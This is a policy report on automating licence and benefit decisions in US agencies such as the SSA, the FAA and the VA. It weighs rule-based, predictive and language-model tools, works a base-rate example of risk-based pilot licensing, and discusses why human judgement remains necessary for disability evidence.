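# Automated decisions on licences and benefit claims, and the need for human involvement

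## Licensing and benefit decisions, and what automating them means

Government agencies decide whether a pilot may fly, whether an injured worker may draw a disability benefit and whether an immigrant may stay. American lawyers call deciding individual cases like these adjudication. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) describes it as settling what a person may claim from the government or owes to it, and distinguishes it from rulemaking, in which an agency writes requirements that apply to everyone. Agencies have stored case files on computers for decades. Software can now also summarise the evidence, predict the outcome or issue the decision, and agencies have to choose which of those tasks to give it.

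### The stages of a case

An airline pilot who wants to fly again after a heart attack needs a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which US airline pilots must hold as well as the licence that certifies their flying skill. A 56-year-old warehouse worker who can no longer lift because of a bad spine wants a disability benefit from the Social Security Administration (SSA). Both cases involve an application, evidence gathering, a legal test, a decision, a notice and, if the answer is no, a possible appeal.

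The pilot fills in a medical history and sees an aviation medical examiner, a doctor authorised by the FAA to examine pilots. Her file will hold the examiner's findings and her cardiologist's reports. According to the Social Security Administration (SSA)'s *Disability Determination Process*, the worker can apply in person, by telephone, by post or online, and he lists his impairments and the places that have treated him. SSA staff review the non-medical side of his claim, while a state agency handles the medical side and decides whether he is disabled, according to *Disability Determination* by SAMHSA, a federal mental health agency.

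The legal test for the pilot is a list of medical standards, and a pilot who has had a heart attack fails it unless the FAA makes an exception. The test for the worker is a sequence of five questions. Is he earning more than a set amount from work? Is his impairment severe? Does it match an entry on the SSA's list of disabling conditions? Can he still do his previous work? If not, could he do other work that exists in the national economy? Officials can settle some claims before the fifth question. For the rest, the SSA has a grid, which Bell describes as giving a yes or a no for each combination of age, education and physical capacity. Under the grid that the agency issued in 1978, a man with little schooling and no transferable skills who can manage only seated work counts as disabled at 56 but not at 48.

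Bell points out that both tests concern the future. A licence depends on a forecast that its holder will meet professional standards, and the fifth question about the worker is a forecast of whether someone with his limits could find a job. Deciding whether an employer punished a worker for joining a union is different, because it depends on a past event and whose account of it to believe. Statistical software forecasts well but is poor at choosing between witnesses. The forecast about the warehouse worker still depends on facts about him, such as how long he can sit, which somebody has to establish first.

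Once the state agency has decided, the Social Security Administration checks a sample of claims before the result becomes final, and then either pays or sends a notice of denial. The worker has 60 days to ask for reconsideration. If he is refused again, he has another 60 days to ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears cases, and after that 60 more to go to the Appeals Council. HDSA's *Stages of the Social Security Disability Process* (2020), a chart from a patients' organisation, sets out this order. The pilot has a shorter route. She can ask the Federal Air Surgeon, the FAA's chief doctor, to reconsider, and can petition the National Transportation Safety Board after a final denial.

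### Three kinds of software

The oldest kind of program consists of fixed rules that staff write out. A programmer could code the disability grid in an afternoon. One rule would return "disabled" if the claimant is 55 or over, has limited education and can do only seated work. The same entries always produce the same answer, and anyone who can read the code can trace a refusal to the line that caused it. Bell notes that with such programs people do all the work of modelling reality. The program therefore covers only what its writers foresaw, and it needs tidy entries, so someone must first reduce a medical file to the words "seated work only".

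A statistical model gets its pattern from past cases. Developers collect files with known outcomes, choose the quantity they want to predict, and run an algorithm that passes through the data repeatedly, adjusting its calculations to make fewer wrong predictions. Coglianese and Lehr (2017) illustrate this in *Regulating by Robot* with the postal service's need to read handwritten numbers. The program tries many mathematical descriptions of shape and keeps those that most often match the right label, without being given a description of a 2. In older statistics, by contrast, an analyst first writes an equation for which factors count and how they combine, then checks it against the data.

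For a benefit claim, the output would be a score, say a 72 per cent chance that a claim with these features succeeds. If the model learned from officials' past decisions, the score predicts what officials would have done, which may differ from what the law required.

The methods that achieve this accuracy make decisions harder to explain. Coglianese and Lehr give the example of a random forest, a method that builds thousands of small decision trees and averages their predictions. An analyst can inspect one tree and still learn little about how the forest reached its score. A correlation in the model also does not establish a cause. If older pilots score worse, their age may not be the reason.

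Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text to predict the next fragment from everything before it, then train them further on examples and ratings so that they follow instructions. Given the worker's medical records and a request for a summary, a model generates the summary one fragment at a time. It can use a doctor's letter, which a rule-based program could not, and it can draft the notice of decision. It can also write a fluent sentence about an operation that never took place, or change its answer when someone rewords the request. Coglianese and Lehr, writing before these systems existed in their present form, doubted that a program could compose the nuanced background explanation that accompanies a new regulation. Current models produce such prose easily, so that part of their account is out of date.

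An agency can chain the three. A language model might extract the worker's physical limits from his records, a rule-based program might check them against the grid, and a statistical model might determine how soon an official sees his file.

### Supporting a decision and making it

Legally, how an agency uses software matters more than what kind of software it is. Coglianese and Lehr distinguish supportive from determinative use. In supportive use, the software gathers or summarises information or makes a recommendation, and an official decides. In determinative use, the software's output is the decision unless someone later changes it.

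Most of the uses Bell found at the SSA in 2021 were supportive. The agency had built a model that estimated a claim's chance of success from a few of its attributes, and officials used the estimates to move likely grants to the front of the queue. A program named Insight checked judges' draft decisions for mistakes, such as citing a regulation that does not exist or misreading the grid. A judge still decided each of those claims. Coglianese (2021) imagines a determinative system in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*. It would import a claimant's electronic medical records and calculate whether the claimant reaches a set probability of qualifying. Coglianese and Lehr imagine a similar system for pilots, in which the FAA would issue licences based on a forecast of each applicant's safety.

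Determinative use, in which software itself settles a matter that courts can review, such as a licence or a benefit, is harder to defend in law than other uses. Coglianese and Lehr see little difficulty in two of those other uses. An agency may lawfully pick sites for inspection at random, so it may surely pick them with a good algorithm, and an official who reads a model's output and then makes up her own mind is using it like any other research. Determinative use is harder to defend because a learned model combines factors in ways that no official specified, does not yield the sort of reasons agencies normally give, and works fast enough to cut out human deliberation. A court may then ask whether the agency has given away power that Congress entrusted to it, whether the person affected had due process (the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees), whether the model discriminates,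 and what the reasons for the decision were. Coglianese and Lehr think careful agencies can satisfy the courts on all of this. Bell is less confident, partly because a model can end up applying a standard that differs from the one the agency has announced.

The line between the two uses is less firm in practice. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reported in July that officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which pays disability compensation to former soldiers, said people would stay in charge of claims. The article also reported a congresswoman's statement that some VA employees found the technology producing incorrect information. In November, Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reported employees' complaints that an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can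 delay or deny benefits. The officials and the employees could both be right, because an official can make the final decision and still wrongly refuse a claim if the tool fails to show her the one record that proves an injury.

### Wrongful grants, wrongful denials and discretion

A wrongful grant gives a licence or benefit to someone who does not meet the legal test. The FAA would make one if it certified the pilot based on an old scan while her arteries were narrowing again, putting her passengers at risk. A wrongful denial refuses someone who does meet the test. The SSA would make one if the warehouse worker qualified but the official refused the claim without seeing the surgeon's report.

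The two mistakes come to light in different ways. A refused claimant has a reason to appeal, but appeals are slow. The Social Security Administration's *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals* gives average times of 226 days for an initial disability claim, 241 for a reconsideration and 284 for a hearing in the year to September 2025. A worker who met the average at every stage would wait 751 days, more than two years, not counting the time taken to file each appeal. Someone who receives a licence by mistake doesn't have the same reason to complain, so the agency must look for the error itself. The FAA has some power to do this. Under the regulations as printed by the GPO (2012), an official who asks a certificate holder for more medical information within 60 days of issue may reverse the certificate within 60 days of receiving that information.

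Both terms are defined by the law as it stands, which is not always the best policy. Bell recalls that in 1960 the FAA barred anyone who had turned 60 from flying for an airline, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. Many pilots over 60 had healthier hearts than younger colleagues. Grounding one of them was not a wrongful denial, because the rule required it. The fault lay in the rule, and applying it more accurately would still have grounded the same healthy pilots.

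Agencies soften such rules by leaving room for discretion, a decision-maker's lawful freedom to weigh circumstances where the rules do not dictate one answer. (Coglianese and Lehr use "discretionary" more narrowly, for actions that courts cannot review.) The pilot with the heart attack fails the medical standards, but under *Special issuance of medical certificates* in the eCFR, the current text of the federal regulations, the FAA may still authorise a certificate for a limited period "at the discretion of the Federal Air Surgeon". She must satisfy him that she can fly without endangering the public, and he may order a special flight test. The FAA's *Guide for Aviation Medical Examiners* adds that she must show this again to get a new certificate. Bell argues for discretion on the grounds that rule-writers cannot foresee everything and that some of what matters in a case is hard to express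 in numbers.

### Why agencies want automation

The most obvious reason to automate is the number of cases. The US Social Security Administration received 2.1 million initial disability claims in the year to September 2025 and completed nearly 2.4 million. Saving even ten minutes on each completed claim would free almost 400,000 hours of work.

Delay is the next reason, though delays have recently eased. The news site Newsroom America, summarising the agency's latest results in *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), reported that initial claims took 40 days less on average than two years earlier and that the backlog had fallen from nearly 1.2 million to 911,000. The agency credits its "digital-first strategy", but that includes call routing and online accounts, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from software that works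 on the claims themselves. The backlog was also 885,000 at the end of the previous year, which suggests that the fall had stopped, if both figures count the same thing. A table from the Social Security Administration shows that its full-time permanent staff fell by about 15 per cent, from 56,645 in the 2024 fiscal year to 48,430 by April 2026. State employees make most of the medical decisions, but losing so many of its own staff gives the agency an obvious motive to look for software.

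Human decisions can also be inconsistent, because thousands of officials apply the same test. Bell regards keeping them in line with agency policy and with one another as the central internal problem of a bureaucracy. Training, written guidance and internal review help, but they cost money. Bell gives no figure for how often two officials would decide the same file differently. The Social Security Administration acknowledges that the time a claim takes varies by state, for reasons such as staffing, but that is a difference in waiting time, not results. Coglianese expects automation to make decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and to leave officials less room to drift from what Congress asked for. A single program would at least treat identical files identically, but if it misread the surgeon's report in the warehouse worker's file, it would probably misread similar reports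 in other people's files.

An agency that wants these gains has to work out which parts of a case software can handle, which parts must stay with people, and who sets the values the software applies. The question of who sets the values is easy to overlook because they can be part of a technical setting. Bell treats the disability test as a society's judgement about which members deserve support. In a system like the one Coglianese imagines, part of that judgement becomes a number, and whoever picks the number decides how sure the government must be before it pays the warehouse worker.

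## Judging a pilot by fixed requirements or by predicted risk

Coglianese and Lehr's automated pilot licence would replace a set of published requirements that an applicant can work through one at a time. Some already involve assessment by a computer, while others depend on the opinion of an instructor, an examiner or a doctor.

### How the FAA certifies a pilot now

A beginner usually starts with a private pilot certificate, the licence for flying without pay. According to CFI Notebook, a reference site for flight instructors, before her flying test she must be at least 17, know English, hold a medical certificate, have passed a knowledge test within about the past two years, have completed the required training and flying experience, and have an instructor's endorsement. The usual minimum is 40 hours of flight time for a private pilot and 1,500 for an airline pilot, with lower figures for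 some military and college-trained pilots. A computer could add up the hours in a logbook, but the endorsement means that an instructor vouches for the student's readiness.

The knowledge test is already automated. The applicant answers multiple-choice questions on a computer and needs 70 per cent to pass. In 2025 candidates passed 89.56 per cent of private pilot attempts, according to Rotate Pilot's *FAA Knowledge Test Pass Rates 2025, by Exam*. For the main airline transport test, taken at the top of the profession, the FAA's *2025 Airman Knowledge Tests* records 9,972 attempts and a pass rate of 99.82 per cent, or about 18 failures.

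The practical test, or check ride, depends on a human examiner. The regulations in the eCFR require the applicant to perform each set task within approved standards, show mastery of the aircraft and demonstrate "sound judgment". An instrument could measure part of this, such as whether a private pilot applicant stays within the required 100 feet of her starting altitude in a steep turn. Judgement is harder to measure. An examiner may close the throttle to simulate an engine failure and watch whether she chooses a field she can reach. Most examiners are experienced pilots whom the FAA designates for the work, and they gave more than 153,000 practical tests in the year to September 2025, according to General Aviation News' *DPE test rates jumped in 2025* (2025).

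Medical certification combines software and people. The applicant enters her medical history in a web form, and the examining doctor issues the certificate, refuses it or passes the case to the FAA. The FAA's chief doctor said in General Aviation News' *On the path to a less frustrating medical* (2021) that about 95 per cent of pilots and air traffic controllers left the doctor's office with a certificate.

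After a doctor issues a certificate, an algorithm scans the application for anomalies. The FAA's *Report of Investigation* (2024) shows that doctors issued 445,613 certificates in the 2023 fiscal year and the algorithm flagged 37,558 of them, about 8 per cent. Analysts settled all but 1,731 of the flagged cases, and a second group of reviewers settled all but 802 of those. A third group settled between a quarter and a half of the 802, and the FAA's medical officers took the rest. The report puts the rest at 200 to 401 cases, but its percentages imply roughly 400 to 600. The pilots could keep flying while staff reviewed their files, so a mistaken flag did them little harm.

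An FAA medical officer criticised this arrangement, complaining that a shortage of doctors was delaying the reviews and letting pilots who might not be fit keep flying. The FAA's investigators rejected the complaint. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, did not accept their conclusion, according to AVweb's *Whistleblower Prompts FAA Medical Review Changes*.

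The current system also uses prediction. The pilot who had a heart attack needs a special authorisation from the FAA, which depends on a doctor reading her file and forecasting her individual risk.

### Replacing the requirements with a forecast

Coglianese and Lehr offered fully automated licensing based on predicted risk as an illustration, in a sentence and a footnote, and did not design such a system. They explained in the footnote that a licensing decision currently depends on whether the applicant satisfies a rule, whereas a learned model could estimate the risk itself from hundreds of variables.

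Suppose the variables included the applicant's medical history, her age, the number of lessons she needed before flying alone and recordings from a flight simulator. The model would compare her with past pilots and produce a score. The FAA would license everyone whose score reached a threshold. By choosing the threshold, it would also choose how many careers to give up for each accident prevented.

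A fixed requirement tests what the applicant has done, while a risk prediction depends largely on what happened to other people who resembled her. If licences depended on predicted risk, two applicants could fly identical check rides and receive different answers because one of them shares more features with pilots who later crashed. An applicant could complete the required hours, pass every test and still not get a licence. Using predicted risk could also help an applicant, since a gifted student might reach a safe score long before her 1,500th hour.

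The proposal combines automation with prediction, but either can be used without the other. The knowledge test is automated and involves no prediction about the individual. Prediction without automation happens when a doctor considers a special authorisation.

As evidence that forecasting can work, Coglianese and Lehr cite research in which machine learning helped courts predict domestic violence when deciding whether to release people after arrest. The FAA's problem is much harder because serious flying accidents are rare, while repeat violence is common.

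### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a licence and 50 of them would go on to have a serious accident. Suppose also that the FAA has a very good model, which flags 90 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of everyone else. The FAA refuses everyone the model flags.

| | Would have a serious accident | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
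| Refused | 45 | 4,998 | 5,043 |
| Licensed | 5 | 94,952 | 94,957 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The model identifies 45 of the 50 true cases. To exclude those 45, the FAA refuses 5,043 people, or about 112 for each accident it prevents.

Few refusals are true cases because accidents are rare. The share of refusals that are true cases equals *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion of applicants who would have an accident, *s* is the proportion of those whom the model flags, and *f* is the proportion of everyone else whom it flags. Here *p* is 0.0005, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.05. Because *p* is so small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even if the model flagged everyone who would have an accident, making *s* equal to 1, the share would be only about 1 per cent. With *s* at 0.9, half of the refusals would be true cases only if the model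 wrongly flagged about one safe applicant in 2,200.

A single error rate does not show this. The model is wrong about 5,003 people out of 100,000, or 5 per cent. Licensing every applicant would be wrong about only 50 people, or 0.05 per cent, but would prevent no accidents. Coglianese and Lehr suggest, from past cases on government procedures, that courts would probably accept an algorithm with an error rate below 5 per cent. If this model flagged 4.9 per cent of safe applicants instead of 5, its error rate would be below 5 per cent, but 99 of every 100 refusals would still go to people who would never have had a serious accident. An agency that reports error rates for rare events should therefore say what share of its refusals were mistaken.

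The example treats an accident as already fixed in each applicant, when weather, maintenance and luck also matter. This understates the model's usefulness, because a flagged pilot who never crashes may still have been a worse risk than her colleagues. About 1 in 112 of the refused applicants would have had an accident, compared with 1 in 19,000 of those licensed, so the refused group's risk is some 170 times as high. That information is valuable, though it is a poor reason to end the careers of 4,998 pilots who would not have had an accident.

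Those 4,998 refusals are wrongful denials if the legal test is whether an applicant is safe, but not if the test is the score itself, because everyone refused would have failed it. Likewise, the healthy pilots whom the FAA grounded at 60 were not wrongfully denied, because they had reached the legal age limit.

### What the agency would never find out

A real model would have to learn from pilots whose records show whether they later had an accident. An applicant whom the FAA refuses does not fly, so her record cannot show whether she would have had one. In the example, the agency would see accidents fall from 50 to 5. This would be good evidence that the model worked overall, since refusing 5 per cent of applicants at random would prevent only two or three. But the agency could not tell which 45 refusals had prevented an accident. If the model wrongly rated everyone who had once taken a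 certain medicine as too risky, those people would not fly, and the data would never include the safe flying that could correct the mistake. The next version of the model would also have only five accidents to learn from.

Coglianese and Lehr note that a model's error rates on test data carry over to real decisions only if the test data resemble the people the agency will judge. The FAA's accident records mostly cover people who have already met its requirements. Students fly alone before that, but only with an instructor's approval and without passengers. The records therefore contain almost nothing about how someone who never passed the check ride would fare with a full licence. A model trained on them could rank qualified pilots, but even when first introduced, it could not safely replace the requirements those pilots had to meet.

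The FAA could fill the gap by licensing some of the people the model flags and tracking their accidents. If it licensed a tenth of them, chosen at random, it would expect four or five serious accidents, and it would have to explain to the victims' families that the model had flagged these pilots beforehand. The FAA could also train the model on more common events, such as hard landings, but these may not predict fatal mistakes well.

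Accidents are also rare, which makes prediction harder. With hundreds of variables and only 50 accidents, some variables will correlate with the accidents by chance. Pooling ten years of records would give 500 accidents, but the older ones would involve pilots who trained differently and flew with different equipment. Some aircraft have hardly any records to pool. Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*, reported in November that the FAA was considering AI to help certify novel aircraft, including electric ones that take off vertically. The first pilots of such aircraft cannot be compared with earlier pilots of the same type.

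A student who fails a check ride learns which task went wrong, takes more instruction and tries again. If the FAA refuses her because a model predicts high risk from her age and the pace of her early training, she can change neither. If the model relies on things she can change, she may change them without becoming safer, for example by logging easy hours in good weather. Coglianese and Lehr see a similar problem for a company whose pipeline is shut down because an algorithm predicts it is likely to fail. The company may be unable to show with physical evidence that the pipe was safe, so it would have to look for faults in the algorithm and its data. A refused pilot would have to do the same, probably with a statistician's help, whatever reasons the law obliged the FAA to give her.

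### What aviation authorities do in practice

No aviation authority appears to license pilots on the basis of predicted risk, and neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency seems to have proposed it. Daleo reported that when the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, described the agency's AI work in November 2026, he spoke of monitoring a space launch, certifying new aircraft and predicting weather. The report did not include pilot licensing among the uses.

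The US Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, does want more prediction, and in its AI strategy it describes moving from studying past accidents to finding early signs of risk. That work concerns the transport system as a whole, although it includes studying how fatigue sets in among critical staff. Under DOT's July 2026 policy, the amount of oversight depends on how often and how persistently an AI system is used and how much effect it has. By those criteria, a model that decided who could fly should receive close oversight. DOT also commits to a public inventory of its AI uses.

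The FAA has reason to look for faster methods. It received about 450,000 medical applications in 2024, compared with a recent average of about 385,000 a year, and the number of special authorisations had doubled since 2019. The pilots' association AOPA reported in *Do your part* (2025) that special teams had cut the queue of undecided cases from 12,500 to 9,100, but that a case still took about 150 days from the doctor's referral to a decision.

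So far the agency has responded mainly with more staff and simpler rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*, reported that the FAA had increased its medical officers from 52 to 78 and given examining doctors more authority over some mental health renewals. In September it proposed a new rule for pilots who control diabetes without insulin, who now generally need a special authorisation. Under the FAA's *Modernizing Medical Standards for Non-Insulin Dependent Diabetes Mellitus Cases* (2026), they could get a certificate at the examination, and the agency expects about 3,000 people a year to qualify. The proposal would replace officials' individual forecasts in these cases with a general standard, the opposite of the direction Coglianese and Lehr imagined.

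The FAA has responded to the shortage of flight examiners in much the same way. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Clears Flight School to Conduct Check Rides for Outside Students* that some students wait two to three months for a check ride and some examiners have charged $1,600. In November, without changing the standards for passing, the agency authorised a Florida flight school to select and qualify its own examiners, who will eventually test students from other schools.

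The nearest thing to an automated pilot medical is a military prototype. iHLS's *The AI Tool That Turns Medical Clearance Into a 30-Second Task* describes MEDAL, which a small team at the US Defense Health Agency built for Air Force pilots. It reads medical records and policy documents together to check whether a pilot meets fixed requirements, and does not forecast accidents. At a hackathon it finished reviews of synthetic records in under 30 seconds, but that speed is weak evidence that it would assess real pilots accurately.

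### Automated driving tests in India

Driving tests have gone further with HAMS (Harnessing AutoMobiles for Safety), a Microsoft Research system that tests drivers with a smartphone fixed to the windscreen. Microsoft's *HAMS* describes a test in which the candidate drives alone around a track. The phone's cameras and motion sensors check that she is the person who registered, that she is wearing a seat belt, and that she looks in her mirrors before changing lanes. The system also tracks the car's path through manoeuvres such as parallel parking and driving round a roundabout. Within minutes it produces a result, along with video that either side can use in a dispute.

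The transport office in Dehradun, a city in northern India, began using HAMS in July 2019 and had run more than 10,000 tests by February 2021. The old system was easy to improve on. Microsoft cites a survey in which 59 per cent of respondents said they had not taken a test, and candidates who did take one had to accept the examiner's result as final.

Microsoft says the system is 98 per cent accurate. If that means 98 of every 100 results were correct, about 200 of the first 10,000 candidates received the wrong result. The pass rate fell from over 90 per cent under human examiners to 54 per cent. An error rate of 2 per cent could explain only about two points of that drop, so most of it must have come from stricter marking or a change in who took the test. The earlier examiners had probably passed many people who could not complete the manoeuvres.

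The accuracy figure measures whether HAMS marked the test correctly, and none of these figures shows that people who pass have fewer crashes. HAMS automates checking whether a candidate met the requirements, but somebody still had to decide that parallel parking should be one of them. A candidate who fails can watch the video, practise and retake the test.

### The case for prediction

Supporters of prediction can point out that the present system is inconsistent and imprecise. Examiners differ, so an applicant's result may depend on which examiner she gets. Coglianese and Lehr expect algorithms to reduce the prejudice and mistakes of human judgement. The road-safety company eDriving quotes Venkat Padmanabhan, the founder of HAMS, who attributes the "subjectivity" that candidates face to the burden on human evaluators.

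It is not clear how much the FAA's examiners differ. Congress has told the agency to set up a national office to oversee them and to report on their use. In February 2026, GAO, Congress's auditing body, learned that the office had begun its oversight but that the FAA needed more time to issue the report. The agency has also proposed asking applicants how their examiners behaved, according to General Aviation News' *FAA Proposes Pilots Complete DPE Survey After Check Rides* (2026). Even if the differences turn out to be large, they would be a reason to measure the check ride better. Cockpit recordings could show whether an applicant held her altitude, much as HAMS tracks a car, without predicting whether she will crash.

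The complaint that the requirements are poor measures of safety is harder to answer. A pilot can reach 1,500 hours by towing banners along a beach in fine weather, and those hours count the same as hours flown through storms. A knowledge test that 99.82 per cent of candidates pass may make them study, but it screens out almost no one. Fixed rules also exclude some people who are safe, as the former age limit did. A good forecast could use information that these rules ignore.

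Some of that information can be used to write better rules. In the proposed diabetes standard, for example, evidence about a group of pilots becomes a requirement that each of them can read, meet and prove they have met. This gives up some accuracy, because any general rule misjudges some individuals, but it avoids leaving applicants with a score they cannot contest.

Individual forecasts are probably most promising for medical risk. A pilot whom the FAA grounds after a heart attack can still have a second one, and her doctors will record it, so a model could learn from people whom the agency refused. It cannot do this for flying accidents. It could also learn from millions of heart patients who never flew, and heart attacks are far more common than air crashes. The model would estimate only the chance of another heart attack, and the Federal Air Surgeon would still have to decide how much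 risk passengers should bear.

A forecast about flying skill is easier to defend as a reason to test an applicant again than as a reason to refuse one. If the FAA gave the 5,043 flagged applicants in the example an extra check ride instead of refusing them, it would add about 3 per cent to the number of practical tests it now oversees. It already treats medical anomalies this way. The extra ride would help only if an examiner could tell the 45 dangerous pilots from the 4,998 safe ones, when all 5,043 would already have passed one check ride.

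## Turning a disability file into evidence a program can use

Unlike a flight examiner, who watches the applicant fly, the official who decides the warehouse worker's claim will probably never meet him, and relies on a file of papers from his doctors, his old employer and his family. Most software for disability claims works on that file by fetching, searching and summarising records. If the software misses something, the official may never see it.

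### What each of the five steps needs

The SSA pays only for total disability. By law, an adult qualifies if a medical impairment prevents them from doing substantial paid work and has lasted or is expected to last at least 12 months, or is expected to result in death. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record* (2026), from a workshop that the SSA sponsored in April, includes slides in which SSA staff set out the evidence for each step of the disability decision. A program could look up only some of that evidence.

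| Step | Main evidence | What a program could look up | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is he earning too much? | Wage records | Whether he earns at least $1,690 a month, the 2026 limit ($2,830 if he is blind) | Usually little |
| 2. Is the impairment severe and lasting? | Examination findings, test results, treatment dates | Whether a test result exists, who signed it and when | Whether the condition significantly limits basic work activities, and for how long |
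| 3. Is it on the SSA's list? | The findings that the list requires | Whether a measurement reaches the listed figure | Whether an unlisted condition is equally severe |
| 4. Can he do his old job? | Work history and all evidence of his limits | What the job usually demands | How much he can still lift, sit and concentrate |
| 5. Could he do other work? | The same, with age, education and skills | The answer in the SSA's grid | His remaining capacity, and whether he could adapt |

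The second step has the strictest rules of evidence. Neither the worker's account of his pain nor a diagnosis or doctor's opinion alone can establish that he has an impairment. The SSA requires signs that a clinician has observed, or laboratory findings, from an "acceptable medical source" such as a licensed doctor or psychologist. A program could check whether a file meets most of these requirements.

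The third step can only help the worker, because the SSA grants a claim that matches the list but never refuses one for failing to match. A program that checked only for exact matches could approve the clear cases and pass the rest to an official. It would never wrongly deny a claim, though it could wrongly grant one by misreading a test result.

For the remaining claimants, the official exercises most judgement in assessing residual functional capacity, the most a person can still do at work despite his limitations. The official must consider every impairment, including minor ones, and every relevant kind of evidence. The worker's own account of his pain counts at this stage. Once the SSA has established that he has a damaged spine, it decides how far his reported symptoms are consistent with the medical findings and the rest of the file.

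Suppose a scan shows that a worker's spine has narrowed around the nerves. He reports that he can sit for 20 minutes before he has to stand. His daughter writes that he spends most afternoons lying down, but a physiotherapist noted that he sat through a 45-minute session. Software can find all four documents and put them side by side, but it cannot determine from the scan how long he can sit, because people with similar scans can have very different pain. Someone has to decide whether the physiotherapist saw him on a good day or he is exaggerating.

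The test for children has the same difficulty. The SSA asks whether a child's limitations are "marked" or "extreme", but its definitions of those terms, "seriously limited" and "very seriously limited", would give a programmer little help.

Officials have long differed over such questions. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), the share of claims granted by individual administrative law judges ranged for many years from 10 to 90 per cent. Some of that range may come from differences in the cases they heard, and the SSA has since made their decisions more consistent. The range is still a reason to be careful about training a model on past decisions, since those decisions came from judges who disagreed with one another.

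### What the SSA's software does with the file

The SSA requests records from the doctors and hospitals the worker has listed, and must make every reasonable effort to get evidence from them before it turns to anyone else. Some providers send records through an automated exchange between computer systems. Others upload files to a web portal, and some still send paper by post or fax.

How a medical record arrives affects what software can do with it. In a structured electronic record, the figures 142/91 come with a date and a label identifying them as a blood pressure reading. A fax is a picture of a page, so a program must first turn it into text and then work out what the figures mean. Kawamoto (2026), in *Technical Capabilities and Considerations for the Use of AI*, told the April workshop that US rules require certified medical record systems to support a common format for sharing data.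 That should help, but the National Academy of Social Insurance reports that about 80 per cent of the material in medical records is unstructured, and that one person's records can exceed 1,000 pages. The SSA's inspector general has estimated that the agency spends half a billion dollars a year collecting medical evidence.

Faster exchange of records does little for a claimant who has few of them. Someone who has no health insurance or has been homeless may be just as disabled as the warehouse worker but have a file of only ten pages. If a program treats a lack of evidence as evidence of good health, it will penalise people for not having seen a doctor.

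Two SSA programmes, Quick Disability Determinations and Compassionate Allowances, use predictive models of the kind Bell described to find claims that are likely to be granted and move them up the queue. Compassionate Allowances covers certain very serious diseases. A claimant whose claim isn't flagged waits their ordinary turn, which may be a hardship but is much less serious than a refusal.

Sorting the queue can also lower the agency's average processing time without saving any work. Suppose an official has two claims, one needing an hour and the other five. If she takes the long one first, they finish after five and six hours, an average of 5.5. If she takes the short one first, they finish after one and six hours, an average of 3.5, though she still works six hours in total. A fall in average processing time is therefore poor evidence that software has made the work quicker.

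The SSA's main tool for reading the file is IMAGEN, short for Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation. It organises a claimant's medical records and highlights what it identifies as key evidence for the examiner. As of April 2025, some state examiners were using it for initial claims, reconsiderations and checks on whether people already on benefits were still disabled. The examiner still makes the finding and must record the analysis in a set of screens called eCAT.

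Medical notes are difficult for such a tool to use because they often repeat old information. One study cited by the National Academy of Social Insurance estimated that half the evidence in records repeated reports from earlier visits. If a nurse wrote "walks without difficulty" in 2022 and later staff copied the note forward ten times, a search may return what looks like eleven observations, even though the worker's condition could have become much worse since the first. A good tool would group the copies and show the date of the original.

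There is little public evidence of how well these tools work. No one seems to have published the obvious test, a comparison of examiners deciding similar claims with and without IMAGEN. The SSA has told the National Academy of Social Insurance's task force that it might also use generative AI to help write decisions.

### AI in the records themselves

At the April 2026 workshop, the SSA wanted to know how AI was changing the medical records the agency receives. Vincent Liu, chief data officer of the Permanente Medical Group, described software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's note. In slides published with Kawamoto's, he reported that about two-thirds of the hospitals using Epic, a common records system, had it. Kaiser Permanente, the health system his group serves, had used such software in more than 20 million appointments.

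This could change the evidence in a disability claim. If the surgeon sees the warehouse worker struggle out of a chair but does not mention it aloud, the observation will be missing from the record unless the surgeon adds it. The software might also draft a normal finding that nobody made. The second step of the SSA's test relies on signs a clinician has observed, so it matters whether the clinician observed them or only approved the draft.

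Liu reported that clinicians still review every draft. He suggested that records written with help from AI carry a simple label where the risk is low and a fuller history of human edits where it is high. An SSA examiner could use that history to decide whether to call the surgeon.

Kawamoto, who works on clinical AI at the University of Utah, was optimistic about using language models on disability files. He told the workshop that earlier models often invented facts but that developers had greatly reduced the problem in recent months. Cost worried him more, since a model may have to process years of notes for one claim. He listed ways to save money, including giving the model less data and doing less double- and triple-checking. Both would make the model more likely to overlook the surgeon's report.

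### Automated Decision Support at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has gone further than the SSA in using software to assemble evidence, and more is known about the results. Unlike the SSA, it pays for partial disability. It decides whether a veteran's condition came from military service and rates its severity from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10. The rating determines the monthly payment. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by GAO's chief scientist, put the cost at more than $195 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

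It can be very hard to judge whether military service caused a disease. A veteran with cancer may have breathed smoke from burning waste on a base 15 years ago, and no test will show whether the smoke was responsible. Under the PACT Act of 2022 and earlier rules, VA now presumes that service caused many conditions if the veteran served in certain places at certain times, so it can look up dates and places instead of making a medical judgement about the cause.

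VA first introduced its main tool, Automated Decision Support, for these presumed conditions. By May 2026 it covered more than 170 of the codes that VA assigns to medical conditions, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. VA plans to add more conditions. The software, part of a $485 million contract with IBM, searches the veteran's file and records from VA and the Department of Defense for key evidence. It then compiles a summary sheet for the rater, the employee who decides the claim.

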